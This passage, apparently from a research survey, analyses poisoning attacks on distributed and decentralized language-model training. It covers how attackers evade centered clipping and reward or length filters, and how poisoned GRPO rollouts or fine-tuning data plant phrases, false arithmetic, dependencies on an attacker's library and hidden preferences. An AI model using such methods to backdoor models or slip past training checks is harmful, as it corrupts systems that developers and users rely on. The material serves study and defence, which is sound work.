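Variance reduction corrects for this by having each worker compute the gradient on its current batch twice each round, at the new parameters and at the previous ones. The worker uses the difference to update the old average, so that the average follows the model as it moves. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the squared gradient then shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/3) over T rounds, compared with T^(−1/2) for ordinary momentum. Their proof assumes that gradients on individual batches change smoothly. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication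 via Double Momentum* (2026) instead applies the running average twice, which roughly halves the remaining variance when the averaging is slow.

### Centered clipping

Centered clipping, the rule that Karimireddy and colleagues designed to go with momentum, starts from a reference point v, normally the combined update of the previous round, and computes

v + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

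An update within a distance τ of the reference point counts in full. The trainer moves any update farther away straight toward the reference point until it is τ away. Each of the n workers can therefore move the result by at most τ/n, so five bad workers out of 25 can together move it by at most 0.2τ. Unlike Krum or the median, this rule never discards an honest update completely.

The formal guarantee is loose. It limits the squared error to 4,000δρ², where δ is the attacker share and ρ is the typical distance between two honest updates. At an attacker share of 10%, this allows an error of 20ρ. The limit grows with the attacker share and the honest variance, as the lower bound requires, but it is too high to show that the error is small.

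In the CIFAR-10 tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, centered clipping with momentum withstood both inner-product manipulation and the attack by Baruch and colleagues, but the paper shows this only as curves. For the Baruch attack, the main text gives five bad workers, while the appendix gives 11 and a shift of about 1.06σ. The formula yields that shift for 11 bad workers and only 0.25σ for five, so the test was probably harder than the main text suggests.

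Özfatura and colleagues repeated the comparison with five bad workers out of 25 and reported the accuracies.

| Rule | Attack | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping | Baruch and colleagues | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| Centered clipping | Inner-product manipulation | 68.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Trimmed mean | Baruch and colleagues | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| Trimmed mean | Inner-product manipulation | 85.0% | 85.4% | 83.9% |

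With a single bad worker running the attack by Baruch and colleagues, centered clipping reached about 87% accuracy at every momentum. Without momentum, centered clipping was less accurate than the trimmed mean under both attacks. Adding momentum restored most of the accuracy that both rules had lost.

The radius also matters more than the original tests suggested. Karimireddy and colleagues had reported good accuracy for radii from 0.1 to 1,000 in tests without momentum and with similar data on all workers. Özfatura and colleagues found that a model trained with a radius of 0.1, a momentum of 0.99 and different data on each worker failed to learn even without an attack.

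### An attack on the reference point

Centered clipping benefits because the older attacks add a harmful shift to the current honest average, while the trainer measures distances from the previous round's combined update. Much of the vector from that reference point to the malicious update therefore just covers the distance to the honest average. When the trainer shortens the whole vector, it shortens the harmful part too.

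An attacker can avoid clipping because the reference point isn't secret. Every worker receives the new model each round, so anyone who knows the step size can work out the last combined update. Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack that places malicious updates close enough to that point that clipping doesn't change them. The harmful shift is at right angles to the previous update. With momentum, the reference point changes direction slowly, so the shifts in successive rounds point in similar directions and add up. The result of each attacked round becomes the reference point for the next, which makes the defense progressively less reliable.

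The malicious updates looked more normal than the honest ones when measured by their angle to the reference point. With a momentum of 0.9 and a radius of 1, the cosine with the reference point was 0.44 for the malicious updates and 0.07 for the honest average.

In the setup from the table above, the attack reduced the accuracy of centered clipping to 22.8% without momentum, 46.2% at β = 0.9 and 48.9% at β = 0.99. The trimmed mean kept 65.9% at the highest momentum, although the attack wasn't designed for it. The number of bad workers mattered a lot. When only one of the 25 workers was bad, centered clipping with momentum still reached 85%.

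Their improved defense makes the reference point hard to predict. The trainer sorts the workers by how closely their updates agree with the old reference point and divides them into groups of similar workers. It then forms small buckets by drawing one worker at random from each group. The sorting is meant to spread similar malicious updates over different buckets. The trainer averages each bucket and clips the averages in turn, using each result as the reference point for the next bucket, so an attacker doesn't know in advance which point its update will be measured from.

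With a momentum of 0.9, this defense came close to attack-free accuracy on CIFAR-10. It is weaker against the attack by Baruch and colleagues when honest updates vary a lot, because the bad workers can then end up in several groups and share a bucket. None of the five attacks tested was designed for the new rule, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who has studied it.

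### Newer tests of the limits

Ruan, Wang and Liu recently tested the two sources of honest disagreement separately. They trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers and no attackers, using several robust rules. When the workers held similar data but used only one example per round, the rules did much worse than plain averaging, and momentum closed most of the gap. When the workers held very different data and used 64 examples per round, momentum made almost no difference. In a further test with both kinds of disagreement and four bad workers, momentum helped against every attack tested, but a gap remained. The same happened on CIFAR-10. These results match the theory, in which momentum removes σ² from the floor but leaves G² unchanged.

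Strong momentum can also do harm. Malinovsky and colleagues varied the momentum while training on CIFAR-10 with the Muon optimizer. The data differed greatly between workers, and five bad workers out of 25 used an adaptive attack. The third column follows from the formula above.

| Momentum β | Average age of the gradients, in rounds | Independent noise that remains | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
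| 0 | 0 | 100% | 73.4% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 42% | 82.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 23% | 74.0% |
| 0.97 | 32 | 12% | 51.0% |

The run lasted only 500 rounds, so at β = 0.97 the workers were sending badly outdated gradients. The theoretical bound includes a term for this staleness that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − β), so a trainer can't eliminate the room for hidden bias just by increasing the momentum.

The same experiments show how much the attack affects how well a filter seems to work. The trainer averaged updates in pairs and took the geometric median of the results. Under mild attacks, plain averaging did as well as this rule or better in all 12 comparisons. Malinovsky and colleagues then let the attacker test only four candidate updates on the actual rule before choosing one. The geometric median now did better than averaging, but accuracy still fell by more than half, from 88.1% to 36.5%. With averaging,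 it fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, no better than guessing.

Momentum is harder to use when only some of the workers take part in each round, because bad workers can then form a majority by chance. If a fifth of a large pool is bad, a random group of ten contains six or more bad workers in about 0.6% of rounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes an attack for these rounds, in which the bad workers push the model back to its starting point. None of the robust rules tested there withstood it without clipping. In the *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) tests without attackers, however, the method that clipped changes in momentum had the lowest accuracy, because clipping also distorts honest updates.

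There is little evidence yet on language models. Malinovsky and colleagues trained one with 38 million parameters on simple children's stories, using seven honest workers and two bad ones. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between for each next byte of text. With the Muon optimizer, the most damaging of three attacks raised perplexity only from 1.88 to 1.94. With ordinary gradient descent, where the model learned much less even without an attack, perplexity rose from 5.0 to 8.0. All three attacks were meant to make the model worse in general, so the small increase under Muon doesn't rule out that the same two workers could have planted a backdoor.

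## From poisoned updates to poisoned samples

In systems such as INTELLECT-2, a bad worker can send only text, and the trainer's own calculation determines what gradient that text produces.

This limits how much a single rollout can change the update. In GRPO, each token contributes the rollout's advantage times the gradient of the token's log-probability, and both factors are limited. In a group of G rollouts, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1). For the gradient, the limit depends on the token's probability. The policy gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the submitted token had probability p, the gradient with respect to those scores has a length of at most √2 · (1 − p), which is 0.014 for a token with a probability of 99% and 1.40 for one with a probability of 1%. So a worker that sends text can't set a plain average to an arbitrary vector,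 and text made of probable tokens has the least influence.

But these limits apply to the size of a shift, and the attacks in the previous sections succeeded with small shifts in a well-chosen direction. Researchers have studied whether poisoned data can reproduce such shifts, mostly in much simpler models.

### When poisoned data match poisoned gradients

In data poisoning, a bad worker follows the training procedure but uses made-up data. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) proved that under certain conditions this is as powerful as sending false gradients. In their setting, each user has a personal model, and a penalty keeps the personal models close to a shared one. An attacker can steer the shared model to a chosen target by sending gradients if and only if it can get arbitrarily close to that target by submitting a dataset.

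The proof turns a gradient attack into a dataset in two steps. Suppose the malicious gradients converge as the shared model reaches the target. The attacker first finds the personal model that would honestly produce the limiting gradient, then uses it to label a large number of examples and submits them. When the system fits the attacker's personal model to these examples, the ordinary calculation produces the gradient the attacker wanted.

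The theorem assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate and malicious gradients that converge. It also assumes that the system recovers any user's preferred model if that user supplies enough data. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have this last property, but deep networks generally lack it. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters without changing what it computes, so the network has no unique set of parameters to recover. The theory still applies to the last layer of a network if the earlier layers stay fixed.

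Hiding the attack also takes more data. In linear regression with N users, a single false data point is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to N and its answer in proportion to N², so a simple outlier test could catch it. The attacker can instead submit on the order of N² points of ordinary size, roughly 10,000 for 100 users. On MNIST, 2,000 made-up images were enough to attack a model trained on 6,000 digits from each of ten honest users. That attack exploited a squared penalty, under which a personal model pulls harder on the shared one as the distance between them grows. When the penalty used plain distance, which caps each user's pull, the gradient version of the attack failed.

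A later paper by the same group covers a wider class of losses. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that poisoned data can force an error proportional to

(f/n) · ζ²/μ,

where ζ² limits how much the honest workers' true gradients differ and μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. No method that learns from the workers' gradients can do better in general. The trimmed mean with momentum achieves an error of this order even when the bad workers send arbitrary gradients, so restricting them to data doesn't lower the floor. The proof requires that a small gradient always means a nearly minimal loss, which is hard to justify for a large language model.

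If the result did carry over, the floor would be close to zero for networks that share one policy and assign prompts at random, because their workers have the same true gradient on average and ζ is therefore close to zero. The floor would be higher if workers chose their own prompts.

Data poisoning may still do less harm on examples the model hasn't seen. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies how much the trained model can change when one honest example is replaced. Limiting that change limits the gap between the model's performance on training data and on new data. For convex losses and one theoretically optimal aggregation rule, poisoned data from f bad workers out of n add instability on the order of f/(n − f), which stays below 1 if most workers are honest. When at least a third of the workers are bad, false gradients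 can add instability on the order of √(f/(n − 2f)), which grows without limit as f approaches n/2.

The proof uses two advantages of false gradients over poisoned data. False gradients can take any value, and the attacker can choose them in response to what honest workers send, whereas poisoned data are fixed before training starts. An attacker who sends rollouts can't produce arbitrary gradients but can adapt to some extent, by writing new rollouts for every version of the policy.

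### Building images from malicious gradients

For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, used gradient inversion, which others had developed to reconstruct private training images from their gradients. The attacker computes a malicious gradient, for instance with Baruch and colleagues' attack, and then adjusts the pixels of some images to bring their gradient as close to it as possible. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than most networks have parameters, so an exact match may not exist.

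An approximate match was sometimes enough to damage the model. With ordinary gradient descent and plain averaging, adding 1% poisoned images to each batch made three of four training runs diverge, and the network's accuracy fell to chance. Keeping the best earlier version of the model limited the damage. When the trainer filtered the images' gradients with MultiKrum, set to tolerate 10% bad ones, 5% poisoned images still drastically reduced accuracy. MultiKrum kept 91% of the poisoned gradients, about the same fraction as it kept overall.

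The attack failed against Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step. The table compares false gradients and poisoned images, both based on the attack by Baruch and colleagues, under Adam and under plain averaging.

| Attacker share | Best accuracy, false gradients | Best accuracy, poisoned images | Passes over the data needed, poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.1% | 67.1% | 4 |
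| 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3% | 66.3% | 7 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 65.7% | 10 |
| 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% | 22 |

So the attacker was much weaker here when limited to poisoning data, although poisoned images could still make training several times slower. Images that had to stay close to real ones did less damage than arbitrary pixel patterns.

Bouaziz and colleagues describe their setting as a worst case. The attacker knows the model's current weights, the optimizer and the aggregation rule, owns similar data, and makes new images at every step. Some of this is routine for rollout workers, who need the current weights to do their job and who send new samples every round.

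Other parts of the experiment don't carry over to text. An attacker can adjust a pixel gradually, but can change text only by whole tokens. The attacker in the experiment also chose the images' labels, whereas a trainer can compute a rollout's reward from the text. Another difference is that reinforcement learning of language models commonly uses Adam, as in the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues. Finally, the image attack was designed to ruin the model, which would show up as a falling reward. The experiment shows that a small share of data can badly damage a neural network, but not that text can imitate any chosen gradient.

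### Why ordinary statistics don't rule out bias

An attacker doesn't need to imitate a particular gradient, though, if it only wants some bias to get through. There is a more general argument that this is possible:

1. A filter inspects a limited number of statistics.
2. Many different distributions of rollouts have the same values of those statistics.
3. Training responds to other features of the rollouts as well.
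4. Rollouts can therefore pass the filter and still bias the model.

Suppose honest answers are 100, 200 or 300 tokens long, each with probability one third, and the filter checks only the mean length. An attacker can match that mean by sending 100-token and 300-token answers equally often and never sending 200-token ones. If the filter also checks the variance, only the honest distribution of lengths passes. In general, a distribution over n outcomes has n − 1 free numbers, and k separate averages can fix at most k of them, so two averages are enough for three lengths. The number of possible complete answers is enormous, so a few averages leave almost all of the distribution over them free.

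The first premise holds for filters that check rewards, lengths or formats, but less clearly for a language model that reads and judges each rollout, because it isn't limited to a fixed list of statistics. Such a judge can still miss things, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers. In their experiments, a teacher model with a hidden liking for some subject wrote short answers to general questions, and filters then removed every answer that seemed to allude to the subject.

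Models trained on the remaining answers often picked up the preference anyway. When asked about its favorites, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave the attacker's answer 96% of the time when the target was Ronald Reagan and 12% when it was Catholicism. Models trained on clean answers never gave it. Draganov and colleagues then tried giving a judge a full description of the attack and, separately, having another model reword every answer. Neither defense consistently stopped the attack.

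This is good evidence for the third premise, since training clearly responded to something the filters didn't detect. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar effect, which a trainer watching only for lost ability would have missed. Scores on reasoning and coding benchmarks typically moved by no more than 0.1 points, while the share of biased answers in free writing rose by as much as 61.6 percentage points.

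But supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every answer, while GRPO makes some rollouts more likely and others less likely, depending on their reward. The main datasets in *Phantom Transfer* also consisted entirely of poisoned answers, a far larger share than an attacker among honest workers would normally supply. And the four steps establish only that some bias can pass, not how large it is or that an attacker can find rollouts that produce the bias it wants.

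### When the trainer knows the honest distribution

Rollouts differ most from gradients in the second premise. A gradient filter has to estimate the true gradient from the workers' updates, so if five workers send 1 and twenty send 0, it can't determine whether the five are bad.

If all workers share one policy, the trainer has that policy too. It can calculate the probability of any submitted answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

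π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the answer's tokens. One pass through the model gives all the factors, without generating the answer again. The trainer therefore has a reference that the attacker can't shift. If the policy implied that an honest worker sends 1 with probability 5%, five or more of 25 honest workers would send 1 only about 0.7% of the time. Seeing that many ones would give the trainer good reason to be suspicious, however many of the workers were bad.

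This advantage disappears when participants train different models, as in the Gensyn system. Even with one model, looking up probabilities is not the same as testing a whole distribution. *Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (Onak, 2009) gives the standard example. Suppose n outcomes should all be equally likely, but the samples come only from a random half of them. Each sample is ordinary on its own, so the tester has to notice that some outcomes repeat too often, which takes on the order of √n samples.

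If an answer contained 100 places where two continuations were equally likely, there would be about 10³⁰ possible answers, and the test would need about 10¹⁵ samples. It would need even more if it had to accept small harmless deviations. *Identity testing under label mismatch* (2021) cites a requirement on the order of n/log n samples for that case, where n is the number of possible answers.

These figures are for the worst case, and a harmful bias is usually easier to find than the absence of a random half of all answers. To teach a model a habit, an attacker generally has to send answers that show the habit more often than the policy would, or link it to a higher reward. A trainer who suspects the habit can count how often it appears in a modest sample. Language also makes practical tests easier, because usually only a few tokens are likely at each position, as *Model Equality Testing*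 (2024) points out. That paper compares a commercial service's answers with those of a reference model, but it aims to detect a different model, not an attacker who chooses answers to pass the test.

The trainer can do better by fixing the random numbers used for sampling. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so a policy with a given seed should always produce the same answer. *DiFR* (2025) observes that many ways of generating text can match a reference distribution, but a shared seed leaves far fewer possibilities. Blagoev and colleagues argue that with public seeds, identical models and bit-for-bit reproducible calculations, another machine could check every answer perfectly, though they didn't build such a system.

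So the second premise weakens as checks approach the full distribution, and with perfect reproduction it fails. Short of that, the attacker keeps some freedom:

- Checks on likelihood and reward separately don't fix which content goes with a high reward.
- Different processors and software give slightly different probabilities, so the trainer has to accept small mismatches.
- Honest samples vary by chance, so a worker can send somewhat more of one kind of answer than expected, for instance by choosing among genuine samples.
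- Workers often use older versions of the policy. If the rules let them choose between versions, they can choose the one that suits them.

For any one habit, it is easy to estimate how much a worker can exaggerate it without exceeding what chance would explain. Suppose a worker sends 96 of the 384 rollouts in a batch, and the policy shows some habit in 10% of its answers. Two standard deviations are about 6 percentage points, so the worker could show the habit in 16% of its answers and stay within that range. That would raise the frequency in the whole batch by 1.5 points. Keeping records over 100 batches would shrink the margin to about 0.6 points for the worker and 0.15 for all the rollouts together, but only for habits that the trainer has thought to count.

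Even a trainer that knows the honest distribution can train on rollouts before they have been checked against it. In the network described in Templar Research's *grail-v0*, outside machines generate rollouts for a central trainer in windows of about six minutes. The trainer uses each window's rollouts in the next window, while validators are still checking a sample of them. The network bans workers who fail the checks. *grail-v0* reports that the delay in checking didn't destabilize learning, but it doesn't describe a test in which an attacker used the delay to teach the model a specific behavior.

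### Counting rollouts instead of machines

Papers on gradient attacks usually count bad workers, which makes sense when every worker sends one update per round. But rollout workers can send very different amounts. In grail-v0, a single A100 processor running the standard software produced about 128 rollouts per window, while the top participant produced more than 7,000, probably with many processors and better software. If that participant were bad and 50 honest ones each sent 128, the attacker would be 2% of the participants but would supply 52% of the rollouts.

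An attacker can have more influence than its share of the rollouts suggests if the trainer selects among them. The grail-v0 trainer receives three to four times as many rollouts as it can use and ranks groups by reward per token and by how much their advantages vary. If an attacker supplied 10% of the rollouts and the trainer kept a quarter of the total, including all of the attacker's, the attacker would supply 40% of the training data.

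Grail-v0 discourages participants from splitting their work among many identities by making each identity's score proportional to the fourth power of its share of the rollouts. Splitting one machine's work equally between two identities reduces the combined score to an eighth. But the same rule favors a single participant with a lot of hardware. The top participant had 55 times as many rollouts as a standard machine, so its score was about nine million times as high.

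An attack's success also depends on how the network divides the work. Blagoev and colleagues found that attacks failed at very low shares when each worker wrote a few answers to every prompt. When each worker wrote whole groups, lowering the share barely reduced the success of the one attack for which they varied it, because honest answers in other groups didn't dilute the malicious ones.

For some attacks, the number of poisoned samples may matter more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models on between 6 and 260 billion tokens of text and found that planting a backdoor took roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of training data. For the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues studied, the share mattered instead, and 2,000 poisoned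 answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This is probably because clean data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger and so do little to weaken the backdoor, whereas every clean answer can weaken a general preference. Neither result comes from reinforcement learning.

### Are large attacker shares realistic?

Many of the attacks in earlier sections used a fifth of the workers or more. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that this share is far too high for commercial federated learning. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. They put the realistic limit at 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for false updates, which require breaking into the device.

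At those levels, even plain averaging was fairly robust. Data poisoning reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and false updates reduced it to 82.9%. On FEMNIST, false updates did more damage, lowering accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%. With robust rules, most attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when 1% of the devices were bad.

The objection is convincing for systems where the operator keeps out fake accounts and attackers have to take over other people's devices. In an open network, however, an attacker can join with its own machines. To supply a quarter of the rollouts, it needs a third as much generating capacity as all the honest workers together. That would be expensive in a network the size of Gboard, but not in one with a few dozen participants. If the network pays for every rollout that passes its checks, an attacker whose rollouts pass also gets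 some of its money back.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also exclude attackers who know the current model but can only poison data, reasoning that anyone with that much access to a phone would send false updates instead. Attackers in an open rollout network are normally in this position, because every worker receives the weights and none can send a gradient.

Their recommendation to limit how much data each device may contribute does apply to open networks. They found this limit very effective against data poisoning. By their figures, a bad device might hold up to 100 times the average amount, so 0.1% of the devices could hold about 9% of the data. In the example above, a cap on rollouts per participant would have prevented one machine owner from supplying half of them. But a cap only works if participants can't easily register again under another name, and it turns away the fastest honest workers,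 whom grail-v0 was designed to attract.

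## Rollouts with ordinary rewards and lengths

An attacker can poison a language model by tampering with preference data, which record which of two answers a person liked better. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to this because a fixed rule computes the rewards and training uses no outside labels. It mentions one exception, the decentralized setting of Blagoev and colleagues, in which untrusted machines generate the rollouts. An attacker in that setting can change what a well-rewarded answer contains without changing the reward rule.

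### One advantage for every token

In GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) defines it, every token of a rollout has the same advantage. Suppose a checker grades only the final answer to a math problem, and a rollout with the correct answer contains the necessary calculation, a slogan and a false remark that the later steps don't use. If the rollout's advantage is +1, training makes all three more likely.

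This also happens without an attacker. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) gives examples of miscalculations and irrelevant detours in responses that reach the correct answer. At successive stages of a GRPO run, the rollouts examined contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens in marked errors, so training on final answers had not removed these errors.

GRPO does correct some of this by comparing rollouts. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that when several rollouts begin with the same tokens, the push on those tokens is the weighted sum of the rollouts' advantages. A group's advantages add up to zero, so if all the rollouts share an opening and have equal weights, training doesn't change the opening's probability. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller) proves that, under mild assumptions,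 GRPO with final-answer rewards is equivalent to a method that scores individual steps. But GRPO estimates these scores from the sampled rollouts, so an attacker who writes some of the rollouts can influence the scores.

A trainer could also use a separate model to reward each reasoning step, as *DeepSeekMath* describes. Blagoev and colleagues expect their attacks to work even then, because such a model doesn't evaluate every word, but they don't report a test.

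### How hard poisoned rollouts push

Suppose a fraction p of a group's rollouts are poisoned and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so each poisoned rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying by p gives their combined push, averaged over the group:

p · √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)).

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, derive the same factor in the form √(k(G − k))/G, for k correct answers among G.

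The push is strongest, at 0.5, when half of the rollouts are poisoned. It is still 0.4 when only a fifth are, because each poisoned rollout then has a larger advantage. A single poisoned rollout in a group of 12 gives a push of 0.28. An attacker who writes a whole group can get the strongest push by poisoning half of the rollouts and making the other answers wrong.

If honest workers write the rest of the group, some of their answers will also be correct, so the poisoned answers' rewards will be closer to the group's mean. When an attacker supplies a share α of every group and the group's mean reward is m, the push is α√((1 − m)/m), which shrinks as the model improves and m rises. Blagoev and colleagues found in simulations that the push was still strong when honest answers earned an average reward of 0.4.

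### Matching the rewards

A worker whose answers are always correct is conspicuous if the others get half of theirs wrong, so a careful attacker would send the usual mixture. In a group of 12 rollouts of which six are correct, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Suppose the attacker writes four of the 12, two correct and two wrong, and puts a trait, such as a particular phrase, into some of those four. No honest answer has the trait. If each appearance of the trait counts equally, the push on it is the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that contain it.

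| Where the attacker puts the trait | Correct answers among its four | Answers with the trait | Combined push |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four answers | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| One correct, one wrong | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both correct answers | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| Both wrong answers | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The attacker's rewards are the same in every row, and the trait is equally common in the last three. Reward values and trait frequency are marginal statistics, which describe one quantity at a time. The bias comes from a joint statistic, the tendency of the trait and the reward to occur together. In general, the push equals the covariance of trait and reward, multiplied by the group size and divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

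*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same idea in a model of training small enough to calculate exactly. In this model, the Price equation from evolutionary biology gives the change in a trait's average level at each step as the covariance between the trait and a weight for how strongly training favors each output. A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward itself, as long as it keeps appearing in outputs that earn reward.

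Matching the rewards reduces the attacker's influence. If honest workers are right with frequency h, the attacker must also keep its share of correct answers to h. If it puts the trait into all of its correct answers and no others, the push is α√(h(1 − h)). The table shows the result for an attacker share of 25%.

| Honest answers that are correct | Push if all the attacker's answers are correct | Push if its rewards match |
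|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.43 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A check on each worker's average reward helps a lot early in training on a hard task, when an attacker can send very few correct answers without standing out, but it barely helps once the model gets most answers right.

A trainer can find the joint pattern by comparing how often the trait appears in a worker's correct and wrong answers. Suppose a worker sends 96 rollouts, half of them correct, and the trait appears in 10% of honest answers whether they are right or wrong. An attacker could put it into 20% of its correct answers and none of its wrong ones, which keeps the overall frequency at 10%. The difference of 20 percentage points is about 3.3 times the standard error, so even a single batch would be suspicious.

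But the trainer has to know which trait to count, and a list of tests can't include a trait that nobody has thought of. The number of tests is a smaller problem. Testing 10,000 traits in this way would produce about ten false alarms from honest workers, but a stricter threshold would avoid them and require only about twice as many rollouts. Traits can also correlate with reward in honest rollouts. For instance, answers that double-check a calculation may be right more often. The trainer therefore needs to compare each worker's pattern with that of other workers on similar prompts.

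*CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that exploits the same gap in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy for a simulated robot learns from a fixed set of recorded movements. The attack sets one sensor reading to its 95th percentile but leaves the readings that normally vary with it unchanged. Each reading stays within its normal range, but the combination is rare, and the policy learns to respond to it with a harmful action.

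They say that this preserves the distribution of each reading, which is only roughly true. They poison up to 5% of the records, and if all the poisoned records contain the same value for one sensor, counting repeated values would reveal them. Their attacker also assigns high rewards to the poisoned records, which a rollout worker can't do if the trainer computes the rewards. But an attacker doesn't always need to control the rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in robot policies by manipulating the simulator, without changing or even observing any rewards.

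### Matching the lengths

An attacker can match lengths in the same way, by sending as many short and as many long answers as honest workers do. It can still choose which answers are correct, and this matters because the training loss treats tokens in long and short answers differently.

The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts, so a token in a short answer counts for more than one in a long answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that this favors shorter correct answers and penalizes longer wrong answers less. The *DAPO* training system (2025) instead averages over all tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight and longer answers have more total influence. Huang and colleagues propose a compromise called Balanced Aggregation, which averages over the tokens of correct and wrong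 answers separately, then combines the two averages.

Suppose every honest answer in the group above is 300 tokens long, and the attacker sends two answers of 200 tokens and two of 400. All four contain the trait, so their pushes would cancel if the answers were equally long. In the next table, a correct 300-token answer with the trait counts as 1. The trait is either a phrase that appears once per answer or a style used throughout the answer.

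| Training loss | Phrase, with short correct and long wrong answers | Style, with long correct and short wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer first (GRPO) | +1.5 | 0 |
| Average over all tokens (DAPO) | 0 | +1.33 |
| Balanced Aggregation | +0.45 | +0.9 |

The GRPO loss divides by answer length, so the phrase counts 1.5 times as much in a short answer as in one of average length and 0.75 times as much in a long one. The two short, correct answers therefore outweigh the two long, wrong ones. A style fills more tokens in a long answer, but dividing by length exactly offsets this, so its effects cancel. When all tokens have equal weight, the phrase's effects cancel and the style's don't. Each loss therefore blocks only one of these methods, while Balanced Aggregation weakens both.

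A trainer gives up little accuracy by switching from one loss to another. Huang and colleagues trained two models on the same math problems and compared their best average scores on six benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 35.8% with GRPO's averaging and 36.0% with DAPO's. A smaller, newer Qwen model reached 49.5% with GRPO's and 48.8% with DAPO's.

In some honest runs, wrong answers are already much longer than correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found this for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters trained with the original loss. The pairing of short correct answers with long wrong ones, which helps the phrase under that loss, may therefore look ordinary to a trainer checking for workers whose correct answers are unusually short.

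Researchers disagree about how much length affects honest training. Liu and colleagues say this effect is part of why wrong answers grow longer during GRPO training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect not very significant in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers generally balance, but finds it more pronounced in a related algorithm called GSPO. That balance depends on the distribution of the model's own answers, so an attacker who chooses the lengths of its answers can disturb it.

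Even a trainer who compares lengths separately for correct and wrong answers can't rule out a bias. In the earlier example, the attacker can give all four of its answers ordinary lengths and put the trait only in the two correct ones, which produces a push of +2. A six-token phrase makes a 300-token answer only 2% longer.

### What models learned from poisoned answers

*Hail to the Thief* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) presents what Blagoev and colleagues believe are the first attacks on decentralized GRPO. They used two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, a general one for grade-school math problems from GSM8K and a coding model that answered math questions by writing short programs. In most experiments one of four workers was malicious and supplied 25% of the 384 rollouts in each round.

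The attackers started with worked solutions to the problems and modified them while keeping the final answer correct. The success rate is the fraction of the honest models' outputs that show the behavior the attackers wanted, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Behavior the attacker wanted | How workers shared the prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | The phrase "All hail to the thief" in the reasoning | Horizontal | Almost 100% within 40 rounds |
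| False arithmetic | 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 gives 5 | Vertical | About 90% |
| Code | Programs load a library that the attacker may own | Horizontal | Over 50% |

A fourth attack made answers needlessly long. The exact phrase seems to matter little, since the team also tried three nonsense words at the start of every sentence and concluded that an attacker can insert practically anything.

The false-arithmetic attack stopped at 90% partly because the models sometimes made a different mistake, such as 2 + 2 = 3, which didn't count as a success. The code attack did worse because many problems don't require any of the library's four arithmetic functions. Some models called a function that the library didn't contain. The library in the experiment was harmless, but a real attacker could add malicious code to it after developers had deployed the model.

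With models of 3 billion parameters, success rates still passed 50% within about 20 rounds, though most attacks took longer to work. Blagoev and colleagues attribute the delay to the larger models' better answers, an effect the formula for the push predicts. The code attack did no better than on the smaller model.

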